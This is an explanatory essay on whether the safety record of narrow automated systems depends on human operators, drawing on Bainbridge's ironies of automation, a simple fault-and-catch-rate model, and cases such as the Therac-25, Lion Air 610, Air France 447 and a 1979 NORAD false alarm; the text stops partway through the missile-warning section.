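# Human operators as the backstop of automated systems, and what their removal does to the safety record

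## The argument from a clean record and the people behind the record

A backstop is whatever stops a fault from becoming an accident after the automation has failed. It can be a fuse, a mechanical stop or a second computer. Very often it is a person, such as a pilot monitoring an autopilot, an engineer watching a power grid from a control room, or a doctor rechecking scans that software has already sorted. All of these people are operators, meaning people who run, watch, check or repair an automated system as it works.

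The automated systems that operators watch are mostly narrow, meaning each handles one kind of task. An autopilot, for example, cannot read a medical scan. These systems have been in use for decades, and companies in several industries are now removing the operators or leaving them so little to do that their skills may be fading. But the systems' safety record comes largely from years when someone was watching. How far that record applies to a system running on its own is an open question. The answer matters for law as well as engineering, because a good safety record is an obvious reason not to regulate a technology.

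### The argument and the three-property test

The argument from a clean record runs roughly like this:

1. Narrow automated systems have worked for decades in aircraft, factories, banks and hospitals, some of them with little human direction.
2. In all that time none of them has caused a catastrophe.
3. So narrow systems are safe even when they act on their own.
4. So a rule against dangerous AI can restrict only those systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, and can leave narrow systems alone.

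A clean record is a period of use without a serious accident, offered as evidence of safety. This inference comes so naturally that it is worth examining whether or not anyone in particular defends it. However, the argument sets a high bar for what counts as serious. Narrow systems have certainly killed people, and a record without a catastrophe can still include accidents.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre bases a policy on the three properties in step 4. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, wants governments to block the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that is strong in all three. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or take consequential actions without significant human oversight, or if someone could easily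 make it do so. Self-driving cars and trading bots qualify. Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks the system wasn't trained for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at whatever the system does best, so AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it despite being narrow.

Aguirre's scheme places the heaviest burden on systems with all three properties. Their developers would be liable for any harm, whether or not a victim could prove fault, and every firm behind the product would share that liability. A system that lacks one of the properties could qualify for a "safe harbor" with ordinary liability, under which fault matters. Aguirre's example is the self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow. It would remain subject to the considerable regulation that already applies to it but avoid the extra liability.

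That looks much like step 4, but Aguirre would still regulate such systems. Under his proposed safety standards, the developer of a system with two of the properties must register with a national authority before training it. Before releasing it, the developer must also submit to independent audits and produce a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. Even a system with one property may need a safety case, depending on its use. Aguirre would move some narrow systems, such as an expert system for virology, up a tier because of what they do. He writes that two-property systems carry higher risk and will take major efforts to manage.

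His reasons for going easier on narrow systems also differ from the clean-record argument because they rest on predictability. A narrow system may produce surprising results, but it generally keeps to the kind of behavior its designers intended. And he defines autonomy by what a system could do without oversight, so a car that can drive itself counts as autonomous even with a safety driver behind the wheel. The clean-record argument, by contrast, counts results achieved with a person in the seat as the system's own.

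### Three ways to lose a backstop

The objection concerns the move from step 2 to step 3. People were watching many of the systems in the record. If they caught faults that would otherwise have caused accidents, the record describes the systems and their operators together, and may be a poor guide to how safe the systems are without them.

Operators can stop being an effective backstop in three ways. The first is complacency, in which operators who are present and competent monitor automation less carefully because it usually works. The second is deskilling, in which operators lose the ability to do a task unaided after automation takes it over. Researchers have recently studied whether this happens to doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance. A deskilled operator may watch closely and notice a problem but handle it badly. The third is removal, as when robotaxi companies took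 out their safety drivers.

Complacency, deskilling and the removal of operators differ in how easily they can be undone. An alarm or a fright may cure complacency for a while, but deskilled operators need retraining. After removal there is nobody to retrain, and after enough years there may be nobody left who ever learned the job. These problems may not show in the accident figures at the time, because an inattentive operator and a watchful one produce the same clean record until a dangerous fault occurs.

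Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the large experimental literature on complacency together with the work on automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts show it as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the aid's wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. On that account complacency has little to do with laziness. Someone with four instruments to watch, one of which has never been wrong, will spend more time on the other three,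 and on most days that is a sensible choice. Detection rates from a laboratory do not settle how often a working pilot or grid controller misses a real fault.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of deskilling is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, then a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge argued that automating a process can enlarge the human operator's problems instead of removing them. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck.

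She begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to eliminate him. But designers' own errors can be a major source of trouble in running a plant. The designer also automates only what he can work out how to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. These leftover tasks weren't chosen to suit people, and the designer may have given little thought to helping anyone perform them. The operator also has to watch the automation and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced to do it.

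Taking over requires manual skill. Studies of plant operators found that experienced operators bring a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot, correct, and overshoot again. This skill decays without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. A person who once ran the plant by hand but has since spent years watching a computer run it may therefore have become inexperienced again. If he takes over, he may make the output swing, and he will then struggle to tell whether the original fault or his own corrections are the cause.

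Operators take over when something has gone wrong, so controlling the plant is likely to require unusual actions. Bainbridge argues that the operator should then be more skilled and less burdened than average. But automation has left him less skilled, and his clumsy control adds to his workload.

Knowledge decays in a similar way. People readily recall what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing what happens. They understand and remember little from classroom teaching without practice. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. On manual plants, they would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. An operator who has only been monitoring and must suddenly act has had no such preparation and must decide on minimal information.

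Bainbridge then reports a concern about who monitors automated plants. In her day the monitors were former manual operators, and the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. If that is right, the first decades of an automated system's record come from unusually good monitors, who learned their skills by doing the work that automation then abolished. Their successors take over a system with a good record but lack that training. A regulator who looked only at accidents would see no difference between the two generations until the later one faced a serious fault.

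Merely watching is no easier. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore detect problems, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge sees a deeper difficulty in that the computer has the job because it makes decisions faster than a person and uses more factors, so no person can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Meanwhile, the control system may compensate for a developing fault and so hide it, leaving the operator without a clear sign of trouble until the disturbance is too large for the system to correct.

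She suggests some modest remedies, such as having operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although a simulator cannot prepare them for a fault that nobody has imagined. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she gives up on the human backstop and calls for a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the process. Her "final irony" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

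Bainbridge reasoned from plant and laboratory studies, without accident counts, and the concern about borrowed skill was a forecast. The mechanisms she describes are plausible for almost any job that a person supervises without doing, but her evidence doesn't show how large their effects are. Her argument can also be used in favor of removing the operator. If monitoring is as hopeless as she says, perhaps he was catching little, and a company that removes him gives up less than the objection supposes.

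### Counting faults and catches

The outcome depends on quantities that simple bookkeeping helps to keep separate. The version below is deliberately simplified for comparing cases and is not taken from any of the works above.

Call a fault dangerous if it would cause an accident when nobody and nothing intervened, and let f be the number of dangerous faults per million uses (flights, rides or scans, say). Let c be the catch rate, the share of those faults that the operator stops in time. Operators also do harm. A pilot may misread a healthy instrument and fly into the ground. So let h be the rate of operator-caused accidents, those that would not have happened without the operator. Then

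accident rate with an operator = f(1 − c) + h

accident rate with nobody, and nothing else changed = f

Removing the operator raises the risk only when f > f(1 − c) + h, which simplifies to fc > h, meaning that the operator prevents more accidents than he causes.

Suppose a company's system has 10 dangerous faults per million uses, and its operators catch 90 per cent of them but cause 0.5 accidents per million uses themselves. If every uncaught fault leads to an accident, the rate with operators is 10 × 0.1 + 0.5, or 1.5 accidents per million. Without them it is 10, nearly seven times as high. Suppose a second company has the same machine and the same catch rate, but its operators cause 12 accidents per million. Its rate is 13 with operators and 10 without them. Both companies could truthfully report that their operators catch 90 per cent of dangerous faults, so judging whether removal is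 dangerous also requires h, the rate of accidents that operators cause.

The same arithmetic shows how little we can learn about the machine from an accident record. If there are 1.5 accidents per million uses and operators cause 0.5 of them, the remaining 1 comes from machine faults that operators didn't catch. That same record would result if the machine had 1 dangerous fault per million uses and operators caught none, 10 and they caught 90 per cent, or 100 and they caught 99 per cent.

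A record with no accidents is only somewhat better evidence. If the true rate were 3 accidents per million uses, a million uses would pass without an accident about one time in twenty (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a million clean uses therefore rule out accident rates above about 3 per million for the system and operator together. If the operator catches 90 per cent of faults, the machine alone could still have a rate of about 30 per million.

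None of the three quantities is constant. Engineers repair faults and improve software, so f usually falls over time, although it may jump when a system is used in a new city or on a new kind of patient. The catch rate varies with the fault. An operator may catch nearly every fault that develops over minutes and none that develop in a second, and an average of the two is a poor guide to the worst case, which is the one that matters for catastrophe. The formula also gives every accident equal weight, whether it dents a bumper or kills hundreds.

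If Bainbridge is right, c also depends on f, because operators get less practice as the machine improves. Suppose that f falls from 10 to 1 in the example above and that the operators now catch 30 per cent of faults instead of 90. The accident rate is then 0.7 + 0.5, or 1.2 per million. The machine has become ten times better, but the accident rate has dropped by only a fifth. Removing the operators would bring the rate down to 1, but if they had kept their old skill, the rate with them would have been 0.6. A company in this position could correctly show that its operators do more harm than good, but its system would still be less safe than one with well-practised operators.

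Companies rarely remove the operator and change nothing else. They may replace the operator with extra sensors, a second computer, or remote staff. The replacement has its own catch rate, which a fair comparison must include. Operators who report the faults they catch also help engineers fix them, so f might fall more slowly once the operators are gone.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a 1980s machine that treated tumors with electrons or X-rays, shows how someone can mistake a backstop's safety record for a machine's. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the case from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators. Eleven of the machines were in use. Between June 1985 and January 1987, Therac-25s gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died.

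The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, was an older machine with a computer added for convenience. It kept its independent protective circuits and its interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from firing in an unsafe state. For the Therac-25, the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), relied more on software for this protection and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. AECL also reused software from its earlier machines. Its quality assurance manager was apparently unaware that some of the Therac-20's routines were in the new model.

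The error behind two of the overdoses, both at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, depended on how fast the technician typed. After the technician entered the type and energy of the beam, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the technician spotted a mistake and changed X-rays to electrons within those eight seconds, one part of the program registered the correction and another did not. The machine then positioned its beam-shaping parts for one type of beam but kept some settings for the other. When AECL reproduced the fault, it measured a dose of 25,000 rads, compared with about 200 for a typical treatment.

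The Therac-20 had the same error, but nobody knew until after the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class arrived, then gave no trouble for months. Frank Borger, a physicist there, linked the failures to the students' unorthodox ways of editing a prescription and found the bug. The protective circuits had kept the beam from turning on, so on this machine the error had only been a nuisance.

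On both machines, f was well above zero. The Therac-20's hardware caught this fault so reliably that no patient was hurt, and anyone who judged the software by that clean record would have been badly wrong. The blown fuses were better evidence, because each one marked a fault the backstop had caught, but nobody read them that way until 1986.

AECL's own safety studies made the same mistake. The analysis of March 1983 left out any remaining programming errors, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them, and gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, the company also used a single failure rate for software events, 10⁻⁴ per hour, and justified it by the software's historical performance. It thus inferred a fault rate from a record and applied it to every kind of software error,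 as if all were equally likely. More generally, Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safe because it has been used heavily, since they regard safety as a property of the whole system in which the software runs. When AECL recalled the Therac-25 in 1987, the redesign included hardware safeguards against software errors.

The backstop here was hardware, so the Therac-25 illustrates the error but isn't evidence of how well people perform in the same position. Unlike a protective circuit, a person can get bored or lose practice. People also cause accidents, whereas the Therac-20's circuits caused no overdoses of their own. For human operators, both c and h therefore have to come from evidence about the particular job.

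## Airline pilots who take over from faulty automation

On 28 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air flew from Denpasar to Jakarta as flight 043. A faulty sensor caused the aircraft's automation to push the nose down repeatedly. The crew switched that automation off and landed. The fault was still present when a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft early the next morning, as flight 610. The aircraft crashed into the sea eleven minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard.

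Pairs like this are rare because investigators usually study the flight that crashed and seldom look closely at flights on which the crew coped. Here the crash led them to examine the recordings of the previous flight, so we can compare a crew that coped with one that did not.

### Lion Air 043 and 610

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's national transport safety committee, traces the problems on both flights to an angle-of-attack sensor. Angle of attack is the angle at which the air meets the wing. If it grows too large, the wing stalls, meaning it loses lift. An engineer in Denpasar had replaced the left sensor because the captain's speed and altitude displays kept failing. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, which a proper installation test should have revealed. The engineer offered photographs of his test, but they showed a different aircraft.

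The MAX also had a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack seemed too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It relied on one sensor. A pilot could undo the movement with the electric trim switches on the control column, but MCAS could act again five seconds after the pilot released them. Two other switches disconnected the trim motor, leaving the pilot to move the stabilizer with a hand-operated wheel. Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS.

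On flight 043 the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started just after take-off. The captain compared the instruments, decided his own were wrong and gave control to the first officer, whose display was good. As the captain looked down for the handbook, an off-duty first officer in the cockpit's spare seat told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer flying said the column was too heavy to hold. The captain then noticed the stabilizer was moving without a command from anyone. He treated this as a runaway stabilizer, for which pilots memorize a procedure, and cut off the trim motor. By then MCAS had acted 12 times in about 3 minutes 40 seconds. A few minutes later he switched the motor back on, but the nose-down movement returned almost at once and he switched the motor off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight, and the stick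 shaker rattled until they landed, about 96 minutes after it had started.

It is not entirely clear who deserves the credit. According to a press account carried by MyJoyOnline, people familiar with the case said the off-duty pilot told the crew to cut power to the motor. The committee's preliminary report of November 2018 did not mention him. The Jakarta Post's *KNKT confirms presence of third pilot who saved earlier Lion Air flight* (2019) reports that the committee's chairman confirmed in March 2019 that the man had been in the cockpit but would not describe his part. The final report credits him with the warning about the dive and the captain with the diagnosis. In either version, the flight had an extra pilot watching from the cockpit, which most flights don't have.

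In Jakarta, the captain wrote in the maintenance log that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed and that a light for the control-feel system had come on. He did not mention the stick shaker, which he took to be a result of the speed problem, or the runaway trim, or that he had cut off the trim motor. The switches went back to normal after landing, so an engineer inspecting the cockpit would have found nothing odd. The engineer followed the instructions for an altitude disagreement, flushed the air-pressure lines, ran a test and released the aircraft. Those instructions did not include a check of the angle-of-attack sensor's readings. A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have led him to check them. Boeing had certified the MAX with such a warning, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not chosen.

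The captain also filed an electronic safety report that night. It was more accurate because it mentioned that a trim system was "running to the wrong direction". The airline's safety department acknowledged the report at about 8.30 the next morning, roughly two hours after flight 610 had crashed.

The pilots prevented an accident, but their intervention left very little in the safety record. If the sensor had started working properly again overnight, flight 043 would have been recorded as a safe flight with a log entry about instruments. Indonesian rules class a failure that could have made an aircraft hard to control as a serious incident, which airlines must report to the investigators. But KNKT found that Lion Air gave its staff too little training in recognizing hazards, and only about 5 per cent of the safety reports in the airline's December 2018 summary were hazard reports. Almost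 all the rest described things that had already happened.

The crew of flight 610 did not know this when they boarded. The cockpit recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's trouble, whereas the captain of 043 had talked with the engineer about the new sensor before leaving. The stick shaker began at lift-off. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began to act, and the captain kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet by trimming the nose back up more than twenty times in about five minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer took more than a minute to find the checklist for unreliable airspeed, then read it aloud while answering a controller who gave the flight eight heading changes.

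The captain then asked the first officer to take over but did not mention the constant trimming. The first officer pulled on the column, eventually with a force of 103 pounds, but used the trim switches only in short bursts, and the stabilizer moved further nose-down with each cycle. The recording ends about a minute after he took control. His training records had already noted difficulty handling the aircraft and finding the right checklist, and the airline had responded with additional briefings.

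On this flight, one pilot countered the fault for five minutes and another lost control of the aircraft in one minute. The average rate at which pilots catch faults does not show differences this large, or the contribution of a third man who happened to be travelling to Jakarta.

### A catch rate built into the design

Boeing's engineers relied on the crew to respond if MCAS failed, rather than treating pilots only as a last resort for problems no one had foreseen. When a manufacturer assesses a new system, it rates each possible failure by severity, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a system with that rating can depend on a single sensor. A failure with the next higher rating, "hazardous", must be rarer than once in 10 million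 flight hours, which generally requires readings from two sensors.

The milder rating depended on the pilots. Boeing reasoned that a crew would readily notice the movement, could hold the nose up with the column or trim the movement away, and would treat continued movement as a runaway stabilizer. KNKT found that Boeing had assumed crews would always respond correctly and in time. US certification rules encouraged this assumption, because the probability analysis for a failure leaves out human error even when the crew must keep that failure from becoming an accident. In the previous section's formula, Boeing set the catch rate c at 1 and therefore tolerated a higher rate of dangerous faults f. Its analysts also did not adequately examine what would happen if MCAS kept acting. They had judged the failure in a simulator, where the cutoff switches were available but, in their view, unnecessary.

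Over 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, Boeing recorded 25 cases on its 737s in which the stick shaker went off during or soon after take-off, mostly because of bad angle-of-attack readings. On older models, such a reading caused a loud false warning and made instruments disagree, but on the MAX it could also put the aircraft into a dive. A mostly harmless sensor failure had become dangerous because of what Boeing had connected to the sensor, much as old software became dangerous in the Therac-25.

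Investigators have described this fault on three flights: Lion Air 043, Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302. The Ethiopian crew did move the switches to cutoff, but then found that they could not trim by hand, and the aircraft crashed on 10 March 2019. Three flights are far too few to estimate a catch rate, and Boeing had withheld the relevant information from all three crews, but one catch in three is still far below the assumed rate of 1.

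Boeing's fix reduced the burden on pilots. In a statement on the accident report, Boeing says the revised MCAS will act only if both sensors agree, will act only once in response to a false reading, and will never move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the column. These changes lowered f, and new manuals and training that explain how the system works were meant to raise c.

### Two Airbuses over water

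On the Airbus A330, computers translate the pilot's stick inputs into movements of the control surfaces, and in normal operation they prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft. Two A330 accidents, eight months apart, began with false sensor data in cruise but had very different outcomes.

*In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) covers Qantas flight 72, an A330 flying from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 with 303 passengers and 12 crew. One of the three units that supply air data to the flight computers began sending brief, wildly wrong values labelled as valid. The autopilot disconnected and the pilots received many warnings, most of them spurious. Two minutes later, at 37,000 feet, the computers reacted to a false angle of attack and commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against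 the ceiling. The aircraft made a second, gentler dive less than three minutes later. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

The aircraft carried three units because its designers had expected bad data. The computers compared the three angles of attack, and if one of the two main readings differed from the others, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked extremely well except when spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart, so that a new one was present when the stored value expired. Airbus had not found this flaw in its reviews, safety assessment or simulations. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340.

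A function meant to keep the aircraft safe therefore caused the injuries. The pilots could do little as the dives began. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, later described pulling back on his stick and getting no response at first. The aircraft lost 650 feet in the first dive, and the crew brought it back to its altitude before it lost 400 feet in the second. The ATSB thought it very unlikely that this design flaw could have led to anything worse, which suggests that the pilots' reactions in those seconds did not save the aircraft from destruction.

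The pilots were valuable for what they did next. They judged that the aircraft might dive again, learned from the cabin how badly people were hurt, diverted to Learmonth on the coast of Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. The investigators called their responses timely and appropriate. The aircraft was designed to hand its problems to a pilot, and the autopilot had already disconnected. If the pilots had been removed and nothing else changed, nobody would have been flying.

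Air France flight 447 shows that pilots can fail as a backstop when automation disconnects. On 1 June 2009, during a flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, ice crystals blocked the A330's airspeed probes. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. According to the final report of the French investigation bureau, the BEA (2012), reliable readings returned within about a minute. The two copilots needed only to hold roughly the attitude and thrust that had been keeping the aircraft level. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and stalled. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three recognized the stall.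 The aircraft struck the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the pilots took over, killing all 228 people aboard.

The copilots had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speeds there. The BEA also looked at about a dozen other flights on which A330s or A340s had lost their speed readings in cruise. Those crews kept control, though their responses were sometimes clumsy. Among these flights, then, crews usually kept control even with this fault, and the well-known flight was the exception.

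Air France 447 is hard to classify. An operator-caused accident, as defined earlier, is one that would not have happened without the operator. Most people would call this one pilot error, and the pilots did stall an aircraft that was flying well. But if that A330 had carried no pilots and was otherwise unchanged, it would still have been over the middle of the Atlantic at night without an autopilot. By that strict test, the accident is a dangerous fault that the operators failed to catch. A designer who meant to do without pilots would have programmed the autopilot to hold attitude and thrust instead of disconnecting, and compared with that aircraft, the crew of 447 look like the cause. The size of h therefore depends on what one imagines in the pilots' place.

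### NASA's 157,000 interventions

This ambiguity affects the best-known statistic on the subject. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) note in the NASA memorandum *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* that analyses of accident data implicate human error in up to 80 per cent of accidents, and that people use this figure to argue for reducing or eliminating the human role. The memorandum cites Uber, which was then planning an air-taxi service and argued that, because pilot error was a leading cause of deaths, the safest course was to reach full autonomy as quickly as possible.

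The conclusion does not follow, because the 80 per cent describes only flights that ended in accidents. Holbrook and colleagues compare it to a story about the statistician Abraham Wald in the Second World War. Officers wanted to armor bombers where the returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to armor the places without holes, since aircraft hit there had not come back. The officers had seen only the aircraft that returned, whereas aviation investigators closely study the few flights that failed and seldom collect anything about the millions that didn't.

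A NASA team tried to put a number on the missing side in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union in North America. The team starts from worldwide jet traffic between 2007 and 2016, in which there were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. It adds a finding from observers who ride in cockpits on ordinary flights, that pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of them. The team then concludes that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributed. The article doesn't set out the arithmetic in full, but the 80 per cent figure supplies the remaining step:

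629,000 flights per accident × 0.20 = 125,800 malfunctions handled per accident

125,800 ÷ 0.80 = 157,250 malfunctions handled per accident involving human error

A malfunction can need a response without being dangerous, so the 157,000 interventions for each failure should not all be counted as accidents prevented. A crew that resets a faulty computer or works through a checklist for a failed pump has intervened, but on most such flights the aircraft would probably have arrived anyway. Holbrook and colleagues say that recovery is seamless in most cases, which might mean that pilots are very good or that most of the problems are minor.

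The NASA calculation does not estimate what share of malfunctions would cause an accident if nobody dealt with them, so it cannot be used to work out what share of these dangerous faults pilots catch. One accident in 629,000 flights is about 1.6 per million, while malfunctions on 20 per cent of flights come to 200,000 per million. If one malfunction in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be 200 dangerous faults per million flights, and pilots would be catching more than 99 per cent of them even if every accident came from a fault they had missed. If only one in 100,000 were dangerous, there would be 2 per million, and the same accident record would be compatible with a catch rate of about 20 per cent.

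But the figure can help show whether pilots make flying safer on balance, a use the article does not mention. They do if they prevent more accidents than they cause. This would be true even if every accident involving human error would have been avoided with no pilot aboard, as long as more than one in every 157,000 malfunctions pilots handle would otherwise have ended in an accident. That assumption about human error is unfair to pilots. Even so, very few malfunctions would have to be that serious, and an engine fire or a loss of cabin pressure could easily have ended in an accident if everybody had ignored it.

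This comparison is with today's airliners, which leave many faults to the crew because there is a crew. A manufacturer that removed the pilots would try to automate their responses, which may be quite easy for a failed pump. The loss of safety would depend on the responses that nobody thought to automate, and there is little evidence about those. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at US airports in which only 12.4 per cent of flights kept fully to the published vertical and lateral path. Most of the deviations had a reason, such as a thunderstorm or slower traffic ahead, but the flight tracks do not record it. Pilots and controllers told the NASA researchers that people seldom report such adjustments because they consider them part of the job. The captain of Lion Air 043 may have thought of his runaway trim in much the same way.

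### Which skills fade

If crews are, on balance, worth keeping, it matters whether they stay good at taking over. Bainbridge expected people who only monitor to lose their manual control skills. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) tested this on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots flew routine and non-routine scenarios with different amounts of automation switched on, while the researchers graded their flying and occasionally interrupted to ask what they were thinking about.

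The pilots' aircraft control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. The mental skills needed for manual flight had declined more. Pilots had trouble tracking their position without a moving map, working out the next navigational step, and recognizing that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

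The study was small, with sixteen pilots in one type of simulator, and it compared pilots with one another instead of following the same people as they lost practice. Many of them had probably learned to fly on aircraft with much less automation, so the results may also overstate the next generation's skills. Yet the pattern fits the accidents quite well. The captain of Lion Air 610 repeatedly trimmed against MCAS, with what looks like sound instinct, but never identified the problem. Flight 043 was different because somebody worked out what the trim was doing.

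If diagnosis is the weak point, the rules on recent practice don't quite address it. US and European airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft or a simulator. This maintains a skill that Casner and colleagues found fairly durable. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a broader approach with reactor operators, who keep an active license only if they work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the control room every quarter. Pilots' regular simulator checks also cover emergencies, and since March 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in hand-flying with unreliable airspeed and in recovering from a full stall. Both are close to what the crew of Air France 447 had not practised.

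Training of this kind may still prepare pilots best for the exercise itself. In a 2013 simulator study, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 airline pilots with stalls, wind shear and engine failures. The pilots responded consistently when an event came as it had in training, but their responses were slower and varied considerably when it came unannounced and in an unfamiliar setting. Real faults arrive unannounced, often with several misleading warnings, so performance at scheduled checks probably overstates the share of faults that pilots catch on regular flights.

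### One pilot in the cruise

Regulators have already had to consider taking one of the two pilots away from the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, long flights would carry two pilots. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, but during the cruise one could sleep while the other flew alone. Airlines now put a third or fourth pilot on such flights so that two can always be at the controls. The proposal would save airlines money on crew, and aircraft makers, including Airbus, have taken an interest in it. A more distant idea is to have only one pilot from gate to gate.

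The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of both ideas from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which reported in 2025. The group examined whether one pilot at the controls could be as safe as two, given compensating measures such as more automation and support from the ground. It concluded that nobody could adequately show this with present cockpits. The difficulties included a lone pilot falling ill or dozing off unnoticed, a colleague still being groggy after an alarm wakes him, the need to leave the seat for the toilet, and the loss of a second person to check the first one's actions.

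The flights above illustrate those reasons. Qantas 72 and Air France 447 both went wrong in the cruise, when the second pilot would be resting. On Lion Air 043, the captain was reading the handbook when somebody else noticed that the aircraft was descending. But Air France 447 had two trained pilots at the controls, and soon a captain behind them, and all three missed the stall. A second pilot provides another chance to catch an error, but two pilots looking at the same confusing display are likely to make mistakes together, so that chance is worth less than if their mistakes were independent. The study leaves open whether a cockpit designed from the start for one pilot might resolve the confusion better than present ones do.

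The pilots' unions are sure that flying with fewer pilots would be unsafe. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, calls the idea "insane" in the union's magazine, and ALPA and its European and international counterparts run a campaign against it named Safety Starts with Two. Both sides have a financial interest, the unions in protecting jobs and the airlines in saving on wages, so their confidence is weak evidence.

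A regulator also could not approve the change and rely on accident figures to reveal any harm. Commercial aviation is so safe that, by an estimate Holbrook and colleagues cite, the effect of a single safety measure can take up to six years to appear in those figures, and thousands of other changes happen in the meantime. If one pilot alone were somewhat worse at catching faults than two, the difference could go unnoticed for years. EASA therefore asked for the demonstration in advance, but did not get it. The agency has since turned its attention to whether what it calls smart cockpits could make flights with two pilots safer.

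## Officers who disbelieved false missile warnings

An officer who believed a false report of a nuclear attack might have helped to start a nuclear war, a far greater harm than the loss of an aircraft and everyone aboard when a pilot misses a fault. Missile warning is the only case here in which a single missed fault could have been a catastrophe. The claim that narrow systems have never caused a catastrophe therefore depends partly on how officers handled a few false alarms between 1979 and 1983.

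The US and Soviet warning systems both used two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and ground radars picked up the missile some minutes later, once it rose above their horizon. Computers processed the data and sent the results to command posts. A warning could not launch anything by itself, so a false one could lead to an attack only if officers at several levels and finally a country's leaders believed it.

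### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main US warning center, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, showed a mass Soviet attack. The center belonged to NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Carter, in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), that a test scenario had entered the live display. The NORAD staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the alert procedure for a mass attack, as they were supposed to.

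The satellites and some of the radars also sent their data directly to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US bombers and land-based missiles. Within a minute, officers at both places noticed that the sensor data did not match NORAD's display. The satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars detected no missiles from submarines, although the display showed more than 200. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to be confident.

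An officer who asked only whether the attack pattern made sense would have believed the warning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) points out that the display showed what an all-out strike on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles should look like.

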